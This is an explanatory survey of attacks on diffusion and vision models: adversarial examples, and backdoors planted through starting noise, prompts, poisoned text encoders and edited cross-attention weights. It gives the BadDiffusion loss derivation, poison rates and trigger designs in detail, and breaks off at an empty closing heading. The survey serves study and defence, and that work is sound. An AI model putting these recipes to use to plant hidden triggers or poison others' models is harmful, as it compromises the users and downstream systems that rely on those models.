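# Adversarial attacks, defences and backdoors in diffusion and vision models

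## Diffusion models and the attacks studied on them

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images by removing noise. During training, it receives images with random noise added and learns to estimate that noise. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps. Text-to-image models, such as Stable Diffusion and the FLUX family, generate images from a written prompt. Researchers in computer vision and security study how diffusion models fail when someone tampers with their inputs or training, and how people can use them to attack or defend other vision systems. Most of the vocabulary comes from older research on image classifiers, which assign labels such as "stop sign" or "cat" to photographs.

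### Training and sampling

Much of the attack literature still works with the formulation that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) set out in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Take a clean image x_0 and draw ε, a block of Gaussian noise of the same size. The noisy version of the image at step t is

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The number ᾱ_t determines how much of the picture remains at step t. It is the product of 1 − β_s over all steps s up to t, where β_s is the variance of the noise added at step s. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps and increased β linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. Under that schedule, the picture's weight, √ᾱ_t, is about 0.28 at step 500 and about 0.006 at step 1,000, when the image is almost entirely noise. The formula gives the noisy picture at any step directly, so training can pick steps at random.

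The network, written ε_θ, receives the noisy image and the step number and has to guess the noise. Its training loss is the average squared error of the guess, over images, steps and draws of noise:

L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(√ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε, t)‖²

An attacker who plants hidden behaviour in a generator alters this loss or the data used to compute it. An image owner who wants to disrupt a generator's training looks for small pixel changes that increase the loss.

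Generation runs the process backwards. It starts from pure noise x_T and repeats one update until it reaches x_0:

x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · ( x_t − (β_t/√(1 − ᾱ_t)) · ε_θ(x_t, t) ) + σ_t · z

Here α_t = 1 − β_t, and z is fresh noise, omitted in the final step. Each update subtracts a portion of the predicted noise, rescales the result and adds a little fresh noise, scaled by σ_t. A deterministic variant, the denoising diffusion implicit model (DDIM), omits the fresh noise, so the starting noise alone determines the image.

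Newer systems such as *UniDG* (2026), a method for generating images of manufacturing defects, are trained with rectified flow, as the FLUX models are. Rectified flow connects the clean image X_0 to the noise X_1 by a straight line, and the network learns to predict the velocity along that line, X_1 − X_0, instead of the noise. Attacks built on the noise-prediction loss must be adapted to these models. Attackers can still reach much the same parts of the system, since the model still takes in noise and outputs an image.

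### From prompt to picture

Running all this on raw pixels takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, reported that training the strongest pixel-based models of the time took the equivalent of 150 to 1,000 days on a single V100 graphics card. Stable Diffusion is based on their solution, latent diffusion, which has four parts.

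An image encoder compresses each training picture into a much smaller grid of numbers, the latent z. A text encoder, τ_θ, turns the prompt y into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of one). The denoiser then does the diffusion work on latents, with the prompt as an extra input:

L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ_θ(y))‖²

Finally, an image decoder turns the finished latent into pixels in one pass. The denoiser in this design is a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks its input and then expands it.

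The prompt enters the U-Net through cross-attention layers, which compute softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V. The queries Q come from the image latent, while the keys K and values V come from the text. For every location in the picture, the layer scores each token of the prompt, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses them to average the tokens' values. The weights for each word form a map of where it acts in the picture. Researchers often use these maps for diagnosis. T2IShield, an early defence against backdoors in prompts, searches them for a pattern that indicates an attack.

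Current generators have largely moved from U-Nets with cross-attention to diffusion transformers, a change described in *SHIFT* (2026). Diffusion transformers treat image and text alike as sequences of tokens. FLUX joins the two sequences and lets every token attend to every other. According to *NanoFLUX* (2026), FLUX.1 has two text encoders, T5-XXL with 5 billion parameters and CLIP-Large with 120 million. *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (2026) notes that FLUX.2 has no single layer where text and image meet.

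*SafeRoPE* (2026) concludes that methods built on cross-attention maps do not apply to FLUX. A detector that works on Stable Diffusion version 1 may therefore have no direct counterpart on a newer model, and a success rate measured on the older design is weak evidence about the newer one. However, some diffusion transformers keep cross-attention.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

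Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. An adversarial example is an input altered, usually slightly, so that a model errs on it. They framed the search for one as an optimisation problem: given an image x, a classifier f and a wrong label l, find the smallest change r such that f(x + r) = l and all pixel values stay in the legal range. The exact solution is impractical to compute for a neural network, so they approximated it.

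Applied to AlexNet, a prominent classifier at the time, the search produced photographs that the network labelled "ostrich" whatever they showed. The changes were so faint that Szegedy and colleagues magnified them tenfold for display. Random noise strong enough to make handwritten digits hardly readable still left a network with 51% accuracy, while adversarial changes roughly sixteen times smaller reduced the attacked network's accuracy to 0%. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on a separate set of pictures. An attacker can therefore sometimes prepare an image on one model and use it against another.

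A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that adversarial examples arise because neural networks behave too much like linear functions. If an attacker moves every input value by ε in the direction that a neuron's weights favour, the neuron's input shifts by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of input values. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so changes too small to see add up to a large shift. The same reasoning gives a one-step attack, which adds ε times the sign of the loss gradient to the image. With ε = 0.25, this attack drove a simple classifier to an error rate of 99.9% on images of digits with pixel values from 0 to 1.

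The version that became standard takes many small steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued for projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats

x^(k+1) = Π( x^k + η · sign(∇L(θ, x^k, y)) )

Each round moves the image a distance η in the direction that raises the classifier's loss L. The projection Π then brings the result back within the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. An ℓ∞ budget limits how much each pixel value may change. A common choice is 8/255, or eight brightness levels out of 255, and the projection clips any change that exceeds this limit.

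Mądry and colleagues also put attack and defence into one formula, in which the attacker maximises the loss over all changes within the budget and the trainer chooses weights that minimise this worst-case loss. Training on PGD examples, now called adversarial training, approximates that minimum. To justify relying on PGD, they started the search from 100,000 random points around the same image. It reached very similar loss values each time, so they conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better. They did not prove this, and they said that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

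Theorists are still at work on the phenomenon, as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) shows by its title alone.

Any claim of safety against such attacks needs a threat model. This states what the attacker wants, can see and can change, and what the defender can see. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues argued in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that without a threat model, nobody can tell which experiment would refute a defence. White-box attackers know the whole model, while black-box attackers can at most send queries and read the answers. Carlini and colleagues insisted on adaptive attacks, which the tester designs with full knowledge of the defence, because most published defences had been broken soon after publication. Random testing is no substitute, because an adversary searches for failures that random inputs would rarely trigger.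 If a system fails on one in a billion inputs, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

They acknowledged that the pixel budget matches real threats poorly, but argued that a model that fails against tiny, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against less constrained attackers too. But a good score under a pixel budget is little evidence of robustness to attackers who exceed it.

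### BadNets and the planted trigger

Adversarial examples exploit flaws in an honestly trained model, whereas a backdoor is a flaw that someone deliberately puts in a model. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a user who pays an outside party to train a network, or downloads a trained one, and checks it only by measuring its accuracy on held-out images. The dishonest trainer wants the network to pass that check while still controlling its answer whenever a chosen pattern, called the trigger, is present.

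Gu and colleagues used data poisoning, which changes a model's behaviour by altering part of its training data. For a traffic-sign detector, they pasted a small sticker (a yellow square, a bomb or a flower) onto images of stop signs and relabelled those images as speed-limit signs. The poisoned networks then classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean signs was 90.0% for the network trained without poisoned data and between 87.1% and 90.2% for the poisoned ones. They also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the poisoned network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

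Average accuracy hides some of the damage to individual classes. With the bomb sticker as trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a user who checked each class separately might well notice. The backdoor also survived retraining, as is often repeated, but the largest reported effect appears to depend on an extra step. When the team retrained the American detector on Swedish signs, the trigger cut accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%. The larger drop of 25 percentage points in the paper's summary matches a version in which they had first amplified the neurons that respond to the trigger, which also lowered clean accuracy.

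### Four measures

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts in which a judge decides that the attacker met their goal. The 90% figures for the stop signs are success rates. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under a stated attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the best model of Mądry and colleagues reached 46% robust accuracy against PGD.

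The other two measures evaluate generators. FID is a distance between the feature statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. Ho and colleagues reported an FID of 3.17 on CIFAR-10 against the training images and 5.24 for the same model against the test images, so an FID value means little without its reference set. The CLIP score uses a model trained on image-text pairs to measure how well an image matches a text. All four measures can be misleading, especially the two for generators.

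### Target, carrier, tool and filter

A diffusion model can play different roles in an attack. It is the target when someone feeds it crafted inputs without changing its weights. Adversarial prompts are one example, including those that bring back an object or style that developers tried to remove by concept erasure, which edits a trained generator so that it no longer produces something. Another example is protective perturbations, small changes that artists or photographers add to their own pictures so that generators do poorly at learning from or editing them. These perturbations are mathematically attacks, although many readers will side with the people using them.

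A diffusion model can contain a backdoor, which a trigger activates. *BadBlocks* (2025) describes how the range of triggers grew from patterns in the starting noise to include text in the prompt, and then the style of an input image. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey, treats backdoors and jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safeguards) as the two main safety problems of diffusion models.

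Attackers can use a diffusion model as a tool against another network. Because the model has learned what natural images look like, it can help make images that mislead a classifier without looking tampered with, and these images need not stay within a pixel budget. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) catalogued eighteen such papers on image classifiers in their survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*. They distinguish attackers who train a generator for the purpose from those who take an existing one and perturb its latents, steer its sampling, or only use it to render images.

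A diffusion model can also act as a filter that protects another model. In adversarial purification, a defender adds noise to a suspicious image with the forward equation, then runs the reverse steps before passing the result to a classifier. The noise is meant to drown out the attacker's small change, and the denoiser is meant to restore a natural image. An attacker can also insert a trigger pattern into the forward equation during training, which is one reason a single account can cover such different research.

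The literature rarely treats these subjects together. Alotaibi and Ahmed describe four largely separate research tracks, each with its own vocabulary and benchmarks. Their catalogue centres on language models, has no category for backdoors and leaves out most purification work on images. Another survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), sorts backdoors by injection stage, trigger type and task, among other things. Each survey leaves out whole roles.

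### When the output is an image

An attack on a classifier succeeds when it changes the right answer. A prompt such as "a dog in a park" has no single correct picture, so judging an attack on an image generator depends on the attacker's goal. The benchmark *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) separates five goals for backdoors in generators: one fixed image, a patch stamped onto every image, an added object, a replaced object, and an imposed style. For a fixed image, comparing pixels is enough. For a replaced object, the benchmark uses a classifier or GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that can process images, and also checks whether the rest of the prompt still appears in the result. A backdoor that turns the dog into a cat is cruder if it also loses the park.

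Sampling is also random. The same prompt gives a different picture for each draw of starting noise, so an attack on a generator has a success rate even on a single input. How much a low rate matters depends on the threat model. A user trying to get past a filter can draw again, whereas a backdoor that fires one time in ten is of little use to someone who needs it on a particular occasion. Randomness also makes it harder to test diffusion models used to purify a classifier's inputs. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that the diffusion model's own noise caused about 170 times as much variation in a purified image as changing the input within the range of an attack. An attacker who tunes an image against one draw of that noise faces another draw when the classifier is used, so a weak attack can make the defence look strong.

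Finally, a generator has more places to attack than a classifier of the kind studied in 2013, which takes one picture. A text-to-image system takes a prompt and starting noise, often with an image to edit, and it consists of separately trained parts, any of which a user may have downloaded from a stranger. The pixel budget has no obvious equivalent for most of these inputs. Eight brightness levels out of 255 is a small change to a photograph, but changing one word can alter a prompt completely, and adding a string of nonsense characters may leave its apparent meaning intact. Papers on prompt attacks therefore have to state their own limits on what the attacker may write, and those limits differ from paper to paper.

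## Backdoors triggered through the starting noise

An attacker who trains or fine-tunes a diffusion model can make it respond to a trigger in the starting noise, which the user normally doesn't look at.

*How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) presented BadDiffusion, one of the first attacks of this kind. The attacker publishes a model online, as many people do with fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion. A user downloads it, computes its FID and keeps it if the score is as good as advertised. The model must therefore produce images of normal quality without the trigger and a fixed target image with it. In one demonstration, a face generator produced a picture of a cat whenever the starting noise contained a pair of eyeglasses.

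### How BadDiffusion works

In normal training, the forward process turns a picture into noise with a mean of zero. For a chosen share of the examples, BadDiffusion instead starts from the attacker's target image y and ends at noise with mean r, where r is another image:

x'_t = √ᾱ_t · y + (1 − √ᾱ_t) · r + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

At the start, ᾱ_t is close to 1 and x'_t is almost exactly y. As ᾱ_t falls, the weight moves from y to r, and by the last step x'_t is close to r + ε. The image r is an ordinary training picture with the trigger pasted onto part of it, so only the trigger stays the same from example to example.

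To produce y, the model has to run this process backwards. The user's sampler is unchanged and does not account for r, so the attacker has to put the correction for r into the network's noise prediction.

The size of the correction follows from a change of variable. Let u_t = x'_t − r. Subtracting r from both sides of the equation above gives

u_t = √ᾱ_t · (y − r) + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

This is the ordinary forward process with y − r as the clean image, so the ordinary reverse step applies to u_t. Adding r back gives the mean of the previous poisoned image:

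mean of x'_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · ( x'_t − (1 − √α_t) · r − (β_t/√(1 − ᾱ_t)) · ε )

The user's sampler computes (1/√α_t) · ( x'_t − (β_t/√(1 − ᾱ_t)) · ε_θ ). Because β_t = 1 − α_t, the two expressions agree when the network predicts

ε + [ (1 − √α_t) · √(1 − ᾱ_t) / (1 − α_t) ] · r

On poisoned examples, the training loss is the squared distance between the network's prediction and this target. Clean examples keep the usual loss. The fraction in the target simplifies to √(1 − ᾱ_t)/(1 + √α_t). Since α_t is close to 1, the network has to add r with a coefficient about half that of the noise in the image.

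For example, at a step with α_t = 0.99 and ᾱ_t = 0.25, the poisoned image has mean 0.5y + 0.5r, plus noise with weight 0.866. The coefficient of r in the training target is 0.866/1.995, so the training target is about ε + 0.43r. When the sampler uses that prediction, the mean of the next image is about 0.5025y + 0.4975r. The step has replaced a little of the trigger image r with the target image y, and the remaining steps continue this until only y is left.

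*TEMPO-Diffusion* (Aiken, Branco and colleagues, 2026) restates the coefficient incorrectly, with 1 − √ᾱ_t in place of 1 − √α_t. That would give about 43 at the worked step instead of 0.43. The original paper has α_t, which agrees with the derivation, but one of its formulas for the poisoned image mistakenly gives r the weight √(1 − ᾱ_t), whereas its definition of the process gives r the weight 1 − √ᾱ_t.

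### How well it worked

Chou and colleagues fine-tuned a public CIFAR-10 generator for 50 passes through the training data, then measured the mean squared error between the target image and the images the model generated from noise containing the trigger. With a grey box as the trigger and a picture of a hat as the target, the error was 0.241 for the clean model. It fell to 0.158 at a poison rate of 5%, 0.007 at 10% and 0.00001 at 20%.

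Their fine-tuning results do not support their conclusion that a poison rate of 5% is enough in most settings, since close copies of the target appear only at rates of 10% or more. A rate of 5% was enough when they trained a model from scratch for 400 epochs, but its ordinary images were worse, with an FID of 18.0 against 8.5 for the fine-tuned model.

The backdoor did not worsen FID, a quality score where lower is better. The public model scored 14.83, while the models fine-tuned with the hat backdoor scored 8.53 at a 5% poison rate and 8.81 at 10%, so a user who relied on FID would have preferred the compromised model. It is hard to tell how much of this improvement comes from the extra training alone. Chou and colleagues report an FID of 28.59 for a model fine-tuned on clean data and call it better than the original's 14.83, which cannot be right as printed.

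The face generator needed more poisoned data. Its error was 0.0033 at a 20% poison rate and 0.00002 at 50%. Its FID was 7.43 at 20% and 7.51 at 50%, both slightly better than the clean model's 8.43.

### Other samplers and other targets

BadDiffusion's success depends on the sampler. Chou and colleagues tested a model with a stop-sign trigger at a 10% poison rate. The error was 0.009 with the original random sampler, often called DDPM, but 0.128 with the deterministic DDIM sampler, only slightly below the 0.148 of a clean model. They attributed this to DDIM dropping the assumption that each step depends only on the one before it. Consistent with this, repeating the derivation with the DDIM update gives a coefficient of about 0.87 at the worked step, twice the DDPM value, so a network trained for DDPM supplies only half of the correction that DDIM needs.

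The same team addressed this in a later attack, VillanDiffusion. According to Lin and colleagues, it starts from a generalised version of the likelihood objective behind diffusion training. It covers models that do and don't use text prompts, score-based models (a closely related family that learns the direction in which an image becomes more probable) and a range of samplers.

Chen, Song and Li (2023), in *TrojDiff*, broadened the choice of target. Their backdoored model can produce varied images of one class from its own training data, varied images of a class it was never meant to generate, or a single fixed image. Their trigger can be a whole picture, such as Hello Kitty, blended into the noise, or a small patch such as a white square. For a blended trigger δ, the forward process is

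x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · (γ · ε + (1 − γ) · δ)

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between noise and trigger, and the process ends at γε + (1 − γ)δ.

On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, TrojDiff reached a success rate of up to 96.9% when the target was a class in the training data, and always above 98% when it was a class outside it. When the target was a single image, the mean squared error was about 0.0001. Chen and colleagues and Chou and colleagues both described their work as the first of its kind. A survey, *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024), treats the two works as concurrent.

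TrojDiff trains the network to predict plain ε, with no correction for the trigger. A special sampling procedure applies the correction instead, so the attacker must control the sampler as well as the starting noise to activate the backdoor. A BadDiffusion attacker needs to control only the noise.

Truong and Le (2026), in *TooBad*, put all three attacks into one form:

x_t = a(t) · y + b(t) · ε + c(t) · δ

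Here a, b and c are the weights of the target, the noise and the trigger at each step. BadDiffusion uses c = 1 − √ᾱ_t, which is 0.5 at the worked step. If TrojDiff's trigger term is taken as a whole, its c is √(1 − ᾱ_t), which is 0.87 at the same step.

### Fewer poisoned examples

Earlier attackers picked a trigger and then trained the model to respond to it. Truong and Le noticed that some triggers took much less training than others, so they searched for a good one before touching the model. They kept a clean model frozen and looked for the δ that minimises

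E ‖ a(t) · y + b(t) · ε − M(ε + δ, t) ‖²

where M(ε + δ, t) is the partly denoised image that the clean model makes from triggered noise at step t. The resulting trigger already pushes an untouched model towards the target, so the backdoor training has less left to do. They also limited the trigger to a fifth of the noise values and to a change of at most 0.15 in each, where the noise itself has a standard deviation of 1.

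On CIFAR-10, with a hat as the target, this attack succeeded more than 85% of the time at a poison rate of 0.5%. An attempt counted as a success if the generated image was close enough to the target. Earlier attacks typically needed a poison rate of about 10%. Truong and Le compared TooBad with VillanDiffusion and with UIBDiffusion, an earlier attack that also uses a nearly invisible trigger:

| Poison rate | VillanDiffusion | UIBDiffusion | TooBad |
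|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| 5% | 38% | 16% | 98% |
| 10% | 96% | 74% | 99% |

At a 0.5% poison rate, TooBad's success rate was 83% with a cat as the target and 81% with a stop sign. Score-based models were much harder to compromise. TooBad reached a 69% success rate on them at a 25% poison rate, while the two older attacks failed completely at poison rates below 50%.

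Truong and Le argue that the low poison rate makes these backdoors a realistic threat, but their result does not show that 250 planted pictures among CIFAR-10's 50,000 would be enough to compromise a model that someone else trains. A low rate matters most to an attacker who can only add a few files to someone else's dataset, while the attacker in their paper fine-tunes the model and then publishes it. The attack also changes the forward process during training, which poisoned files alone cannot do.

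TooBad's clearer gains are in speed and concealment. At a 5% poison rate, it came close to its final success rate after three to five epochs, while the older attacks needed 30 to 50 epochs at a 10% poison rate. Truong and Le also report that three detectors failed to find the trigger.

### Who chooses the noise?

To use any of these backdoors, an attacker has to put the trigger into the starting noise. When a victim runs a downloaded model, their own computer draws that noise at random. Aiken and colleagues argue that such attacks therefore have little practical value, however well hidden the trigger is.

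Random noise is also unlikely to trigger the backdoor by chance. The grey box in the main BadDiffusion experiments covers 14 by 14 pixels in three colours, or 588 values. If a trigger of that size shifts each value by half a standard deviation, the whole pattern lies about 12 standard deviations from the mean of ordinary noise, measured along the direction of the trigger. A random draw will practically never come close to that.

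An attacker who can choose the starting noise usually also receives the resulting image, so a backdoor with a fixed target would give them a picture they already had.

The objection is weaker for models that take a picture as input, because an attacker can easily supply one, for example by sending it to a person who then edits it. Chou and colleagues also tested BadDiffusion on inpainting, in which a model restores damaged or missing parts of a picture. The backdoored model repaired ordinary pictures but produced the target when the picture contained the trigger.

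### Poisoning classifiers through generated data

Aiken and colleagues designed TEMPO-Diffusion to work without access to the victim's noise. The attacker publishes a generator that takes a class label, such as a type of traffic sign. The victim uses it to make extra training pictures for a classifier, a common way to enlarge a small dataset. For one class, some of the pictures contain a small patch, and the classifier learns to link the patch to that class. The attacker can then mislead the classifier by showing it the patch, as Gu and colleagues did with their Post-it note.

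The generator's poisoned training examples contain a trigger in the noise, as in BadDiffusion, but only during some of the diffusion steps, for example between steps 750 and 250 of 1,000. Examples from other classes also contain the trigger but keep their normal target, so the generator learns to respond to the trigger only when asked for the victim class.

After this training, the generator produces the patch in some victim-class pictures even when it starts from ordinary noise. The attacker can influence how often this happens by changing the trigger's size and timing. On a set of German traffic signs, the patch appeared in about 15% of such pictures with triggers of 4 by 4 pixels, and in about 1% with triggers of 8 by 8 pixels. This may be partly because a smaller trigger is closer to ordinary noise. Triggers confined to the last 500 denoising steps largely failed, and Aiken and colleagues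 suggest that those steps have too little influence on the image.

For the main traffic-sign test, they built CALISA, a dataset of Canadian and American signs in 40 classes, with 1,000 training and 200 test pictures per class. The patch was a magenta square of 8 by 8 pixels. They generated 1,000 pictures per class, trained a standard classifier (ResNet-50) on them, and added the square to test pictures.

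They tried three designs. In the one-to-one design, a request for the victim class sometimes yields a patched sign from one other chosen class. In the all-to-one design, the patched sign can come from any class. In the same-class design, the patched sign comes from the requested class, so its label is correct and checking labels doesn't expose the attack. Each cell below gives the result with DDPM sampling, then with DDIM.

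| Design | Victim-class pictures with the patch | Attack success on the classifier | Accuracy on clean signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | – | 2.5% / 0.7% | 98.2% / 97.7% |
| One-to-one | 2.7% / 3.9% | 100% / 53.8% | 97.5% / 97.9% |
| Same-class | 11.7% / 13.3% | 64.4% / 28.6% | 97.3% / 97.6% |
| All-to-one | 18.4% / 14.8% | 86.9% / 96.5% | 97.5% / 97.7% |

If the 2.7% rate held during generation of the training set, about 27 of its 40,000 pictures contained the patch, yet the attack on the classifier succeeded every time. Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in every case. The generator's FID was slightly better than a clean generator's, so the usual quality checks would not have revealed a problem.

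The one-to-one attack was meant to cause errors on a single class of sign, but the classifier also misread patched signs from other classes. Aiken and colleagues conclude that such targeted attacks do not work yet. The ranking of the three designs changes with the sampler, which the victim chooses. The magenta square is easy to spot, and they used it so that software could count the patches automatically. They say that subtler patches would be possible, but these results do not show how well those would work.

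Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Stealthy Backdoor Pandemic by Infecting a Single Diffusion Model*, extend the idea to text-to-image models that people use unmodified to produce training data. Their attack, Eidolon, spreads a backdoor from one generator to many downstream models without the attacker taking part in their training. They propose four tests that an attack must pass to spread this way, and report that only Eidolon passed them across various datasets and model architectures. The team devised both the attack and the tests, so other researchers would need to apply the tests to judge how demanding they are.

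### Using a backdoor to lock a model

Model owners can use the same mechanism. A hidden response that only the owner knows how to trigger could help prove where a copied model came from, as a watermark does. *GoodDiffusion* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead aims to stop a thief from using the model at all.

GoodDiffusion works with diffusion bridge models, which turn one kind of picture into another, such as a blurred photograph into a sharp one. The input picture takes the place of the starting noise and can carry a faint pattern called a signature. GoodDiffusion reverses the usual backdoor, so the model works normally only if the signature is valid and otherwise returns a fixed warning image. The owner runs the service that issues signatures and keeps it separate from the model, so a thief who copies the model does not get the service.

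A single fixed signature protected the model poorly. Qin and colleagues simulated a thief who has the full model and some matching input and output pictures, and who searches for a pattern that unlocks it. The recovered pattern worked in 98.5% of attempts at enlarging pictures, 69.2% at inpainting and 99.97% at deblurring.

They therefore trained a second network to make a different signature for each picture. The same search then unlocked the model on at most 0.04% of attempts. In the main tests on CelebA, pictures without a signature were accepted at most 0.06% of the time, and the model wrongly rejected at most 0.25% of authorised requests.

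This protection lowers image quality for authorised users. When enlarging faces, the FID rose from 12.68 to 16.22 with one bridge model and from 13.42 to 28.64 with another. The simulated thief looked only for a single pattern that would work on every picture. A thief with matching pairs of pictures could instead try to fine-tune the stolen model until it no longer needs a signature, or train a substitute for the signature network.

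## Backdoors triggered through the prompt

An attacker has little control over the starting noise on someone else's computer but can more easily influence or predict the prompt. People copy prompts from websites, let other software rewrite them, and mostly use the same common words. A backdoor triggered by a character, word or phrase can therefore activate while the victim is using the model normally.

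Lin and colleagues, whose benchmark BackdoorDM covers both kinds of trigger, describe the attacker's training goal with a single loss:

L = α · L_prompt + β · L_noise + γ · L_normal

Let M be the clean model and M̂ the copy that the attacker is changing. For a prompt y and starting noise ε, the prompt term is

L_prompt = Σ ‖ M̂(y_trigger, ε) − π( M(y_target, ε) ) ‖²

Here y_trigger is the prompt containing the trigger, and y_target is the prompt the attacker wants the model to follow instead. The attacker gets y_target by adding, deleting or replacing words in y. The function π can also change the picture, for example by stamping a patch on it or swapping it for a fixed image. The noise term does the same for triggers in the starting noise. The last term, Σ ‖ M̂(y, ε) − M(y, ε) ‖², penalises any difference from the clean model on ordinary prompts.

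BadDiffusion and TrojDiff set α to zero because their triggers are only in the noise. Most prompt attacks set β to zero and weight only the other two terms. BadT2I gives each 0.5, while Rickrolling gives the backdoor 0.1 and normal behaviour 1. These weights are not comparable across attacks because the formula compares finished pictures, whereas Rickrolling compares encoded text and BadT2I compares noise predictions.

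The benchmark covers five kinds of backdoor target: a fixed image, a patch, an added object, a replaced object and a style. The patch can also be a faint overlay on the whole image. Lin and colleagues proposed the added-object target themselves and adapted existing attacks to produce it.

### Poisoning the text encoder

Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, changed only the text encoder of Stable Diffusion. They started with two copies of the encoder, a frozen teacher E and a student Ẽ, and trained the student on

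L = L_utility + β · L_backdoor

The backdoor loss is the average distance between the student encoder's output Ẽ(prompt with trigger) and the teacher encoder's output E(target prompt). The utility loss is the average distance between the two encoders' outputs on clean prompts. Both losses measure distance with cosine similarity. The denoiser receives the prompt only as the encoder's output, so if the student encodes a triggered prompt the way the teacher encodes "a portrait of Rick Astley", the denoiser draws Rick Astley.

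When triggered, a backdoored model either ignores the user's prompt and follows a hidden one, or adds an attribute, such as a style, and follows the rest of the prompt. The trigger can be an emoji, an acronym, an ordinary word, or a letter from another alphabet that looks like a Latin letter. Struppek and colleagues suggest that an attacker could insert these lookalike letters through a tool for improving prompts. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical, Generalizable and Robust Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, argue that a simple check for unusual characters would detect the letters.

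The attacker needs the public encoder and a small collection of text, but no images and no knowledge of the system the victim will use the encoder in. Adding one backdoor took less than two minutes. Most applications use a downloaded encoder as it is, so the backdoor usually doesn't have to survive further training.

The same method can make a generator safer. Struppek and colleagues used it for a form of concept erasure, remapping words linked to nudity or violence so that the encoder no longer represented their original meanings.

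### Retraining the denoiser

An attacker who changes only the encoder can make the generator draw anything a prompt could describe, but has little control over individual pixels. Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, criticised Rickrolling for this lack of control and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion's U-Net instead. Their attack, BadT2I, assumes that the attacker controls training, either because the victim outsourced it or started from a model the attacker released.

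To make the model add a patch, they minimise

L = λ · E ‖ ε_θ(z_p,t, t, c_trigger) − ε ‖² + (1 − λ) · E ‖ ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − ε̂(z_t, t, c) ‖²

The first part is the ordinary diffusion loss on pictures that contain the patch, paired with captions that contain the trigger. The second part keeps the model close to ε̂, a frozen copy of the clean U-Net, on normal captions.

Replacing an object takes a different approach. To turn dogs into cats, Zhai and colleagues take pictures of cats and change the captions, so that "cat" becomes "dog" and the trigger is added. The loss is

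E ‖ ε_θ(z_cat,t, t, c_dog+trigger) − ε̂(z_cat,t, t, c_cat) ‖²

Given the same noisy picture of a cat, the model learns to predict from the altered caption what the clean model predicts from the true one, so the attacker doesn't need to edit any pictures of dogs. Training on the clean model's predictions instead of the raw noise also makes the model less likely to memorise the small training set. The object attack used at most 500 selected pictures, while the patch and style attacks could use general collections of captioned pictures. The shortest fine-tuning run took 2,000 steps.

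### Editing the weights directly

An attacker can also implant a backdoor without training on images, by editing the cross-attention weights directly. In a cross-attention layer, the keys and values that carry the prompt are K = W_k · c and V = W_v · c, where c is the encoded text. If the attacker changes W_k and W_v so that the trigger produces the target's keys and values, the rest of the network behaves as if the user had asked for the target. Because the matrices act linearly, finding them is a least-squares problem, which takes very little computation. EvilEdit, published in 2024, edits these layers, and its title gives the time needed as one second. The attacker needs access to the weights and must then persuade someone to use the edited model.

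Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, used a similar edit but replaced the trigger word with a meaning. Their attack, SemBD, activates when a prompt describes a chosen combination of subject, action, object and scene, in whatever words. They wrote 11 versions of one trigger sentence and trained the matrices to satisfy

‖ W_k · c_trigger − W_k,clean · c_target ‖² + the same term for W_v

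with a weight on each term. They then tested the model on 100 new paraphrases written by GPT-5, and all of them activated the backdoor.

A backdoor triggered by meaning might also activate on prompts that only resemble the trigger. Without a second loss to prevent this, fragments of the trigger sentence activated the backdoor 78% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 81% on the larger SDXL. Chen and colleagues added a loss that keeps the model's response to such fragments unchanged, which reduced the rates to 3% and 6%.

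Those low rates were measured on the same type of fragment used in training, and the rates were higher for GPT-5 paraphrases with one element removed. On SDXL, prompts without the subject activated the backdoor 37.8% of the time and prompts without the scene 30%, compared with 7% and 17.8% on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Unrelated prompts never activated it. An ordinary user who happens to describe the scene will also activate the backdoor, so the attacker has to choose a scene common enough to be useful but rare enough that people don't notice the fault.

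### Personalisation and shared add-ons

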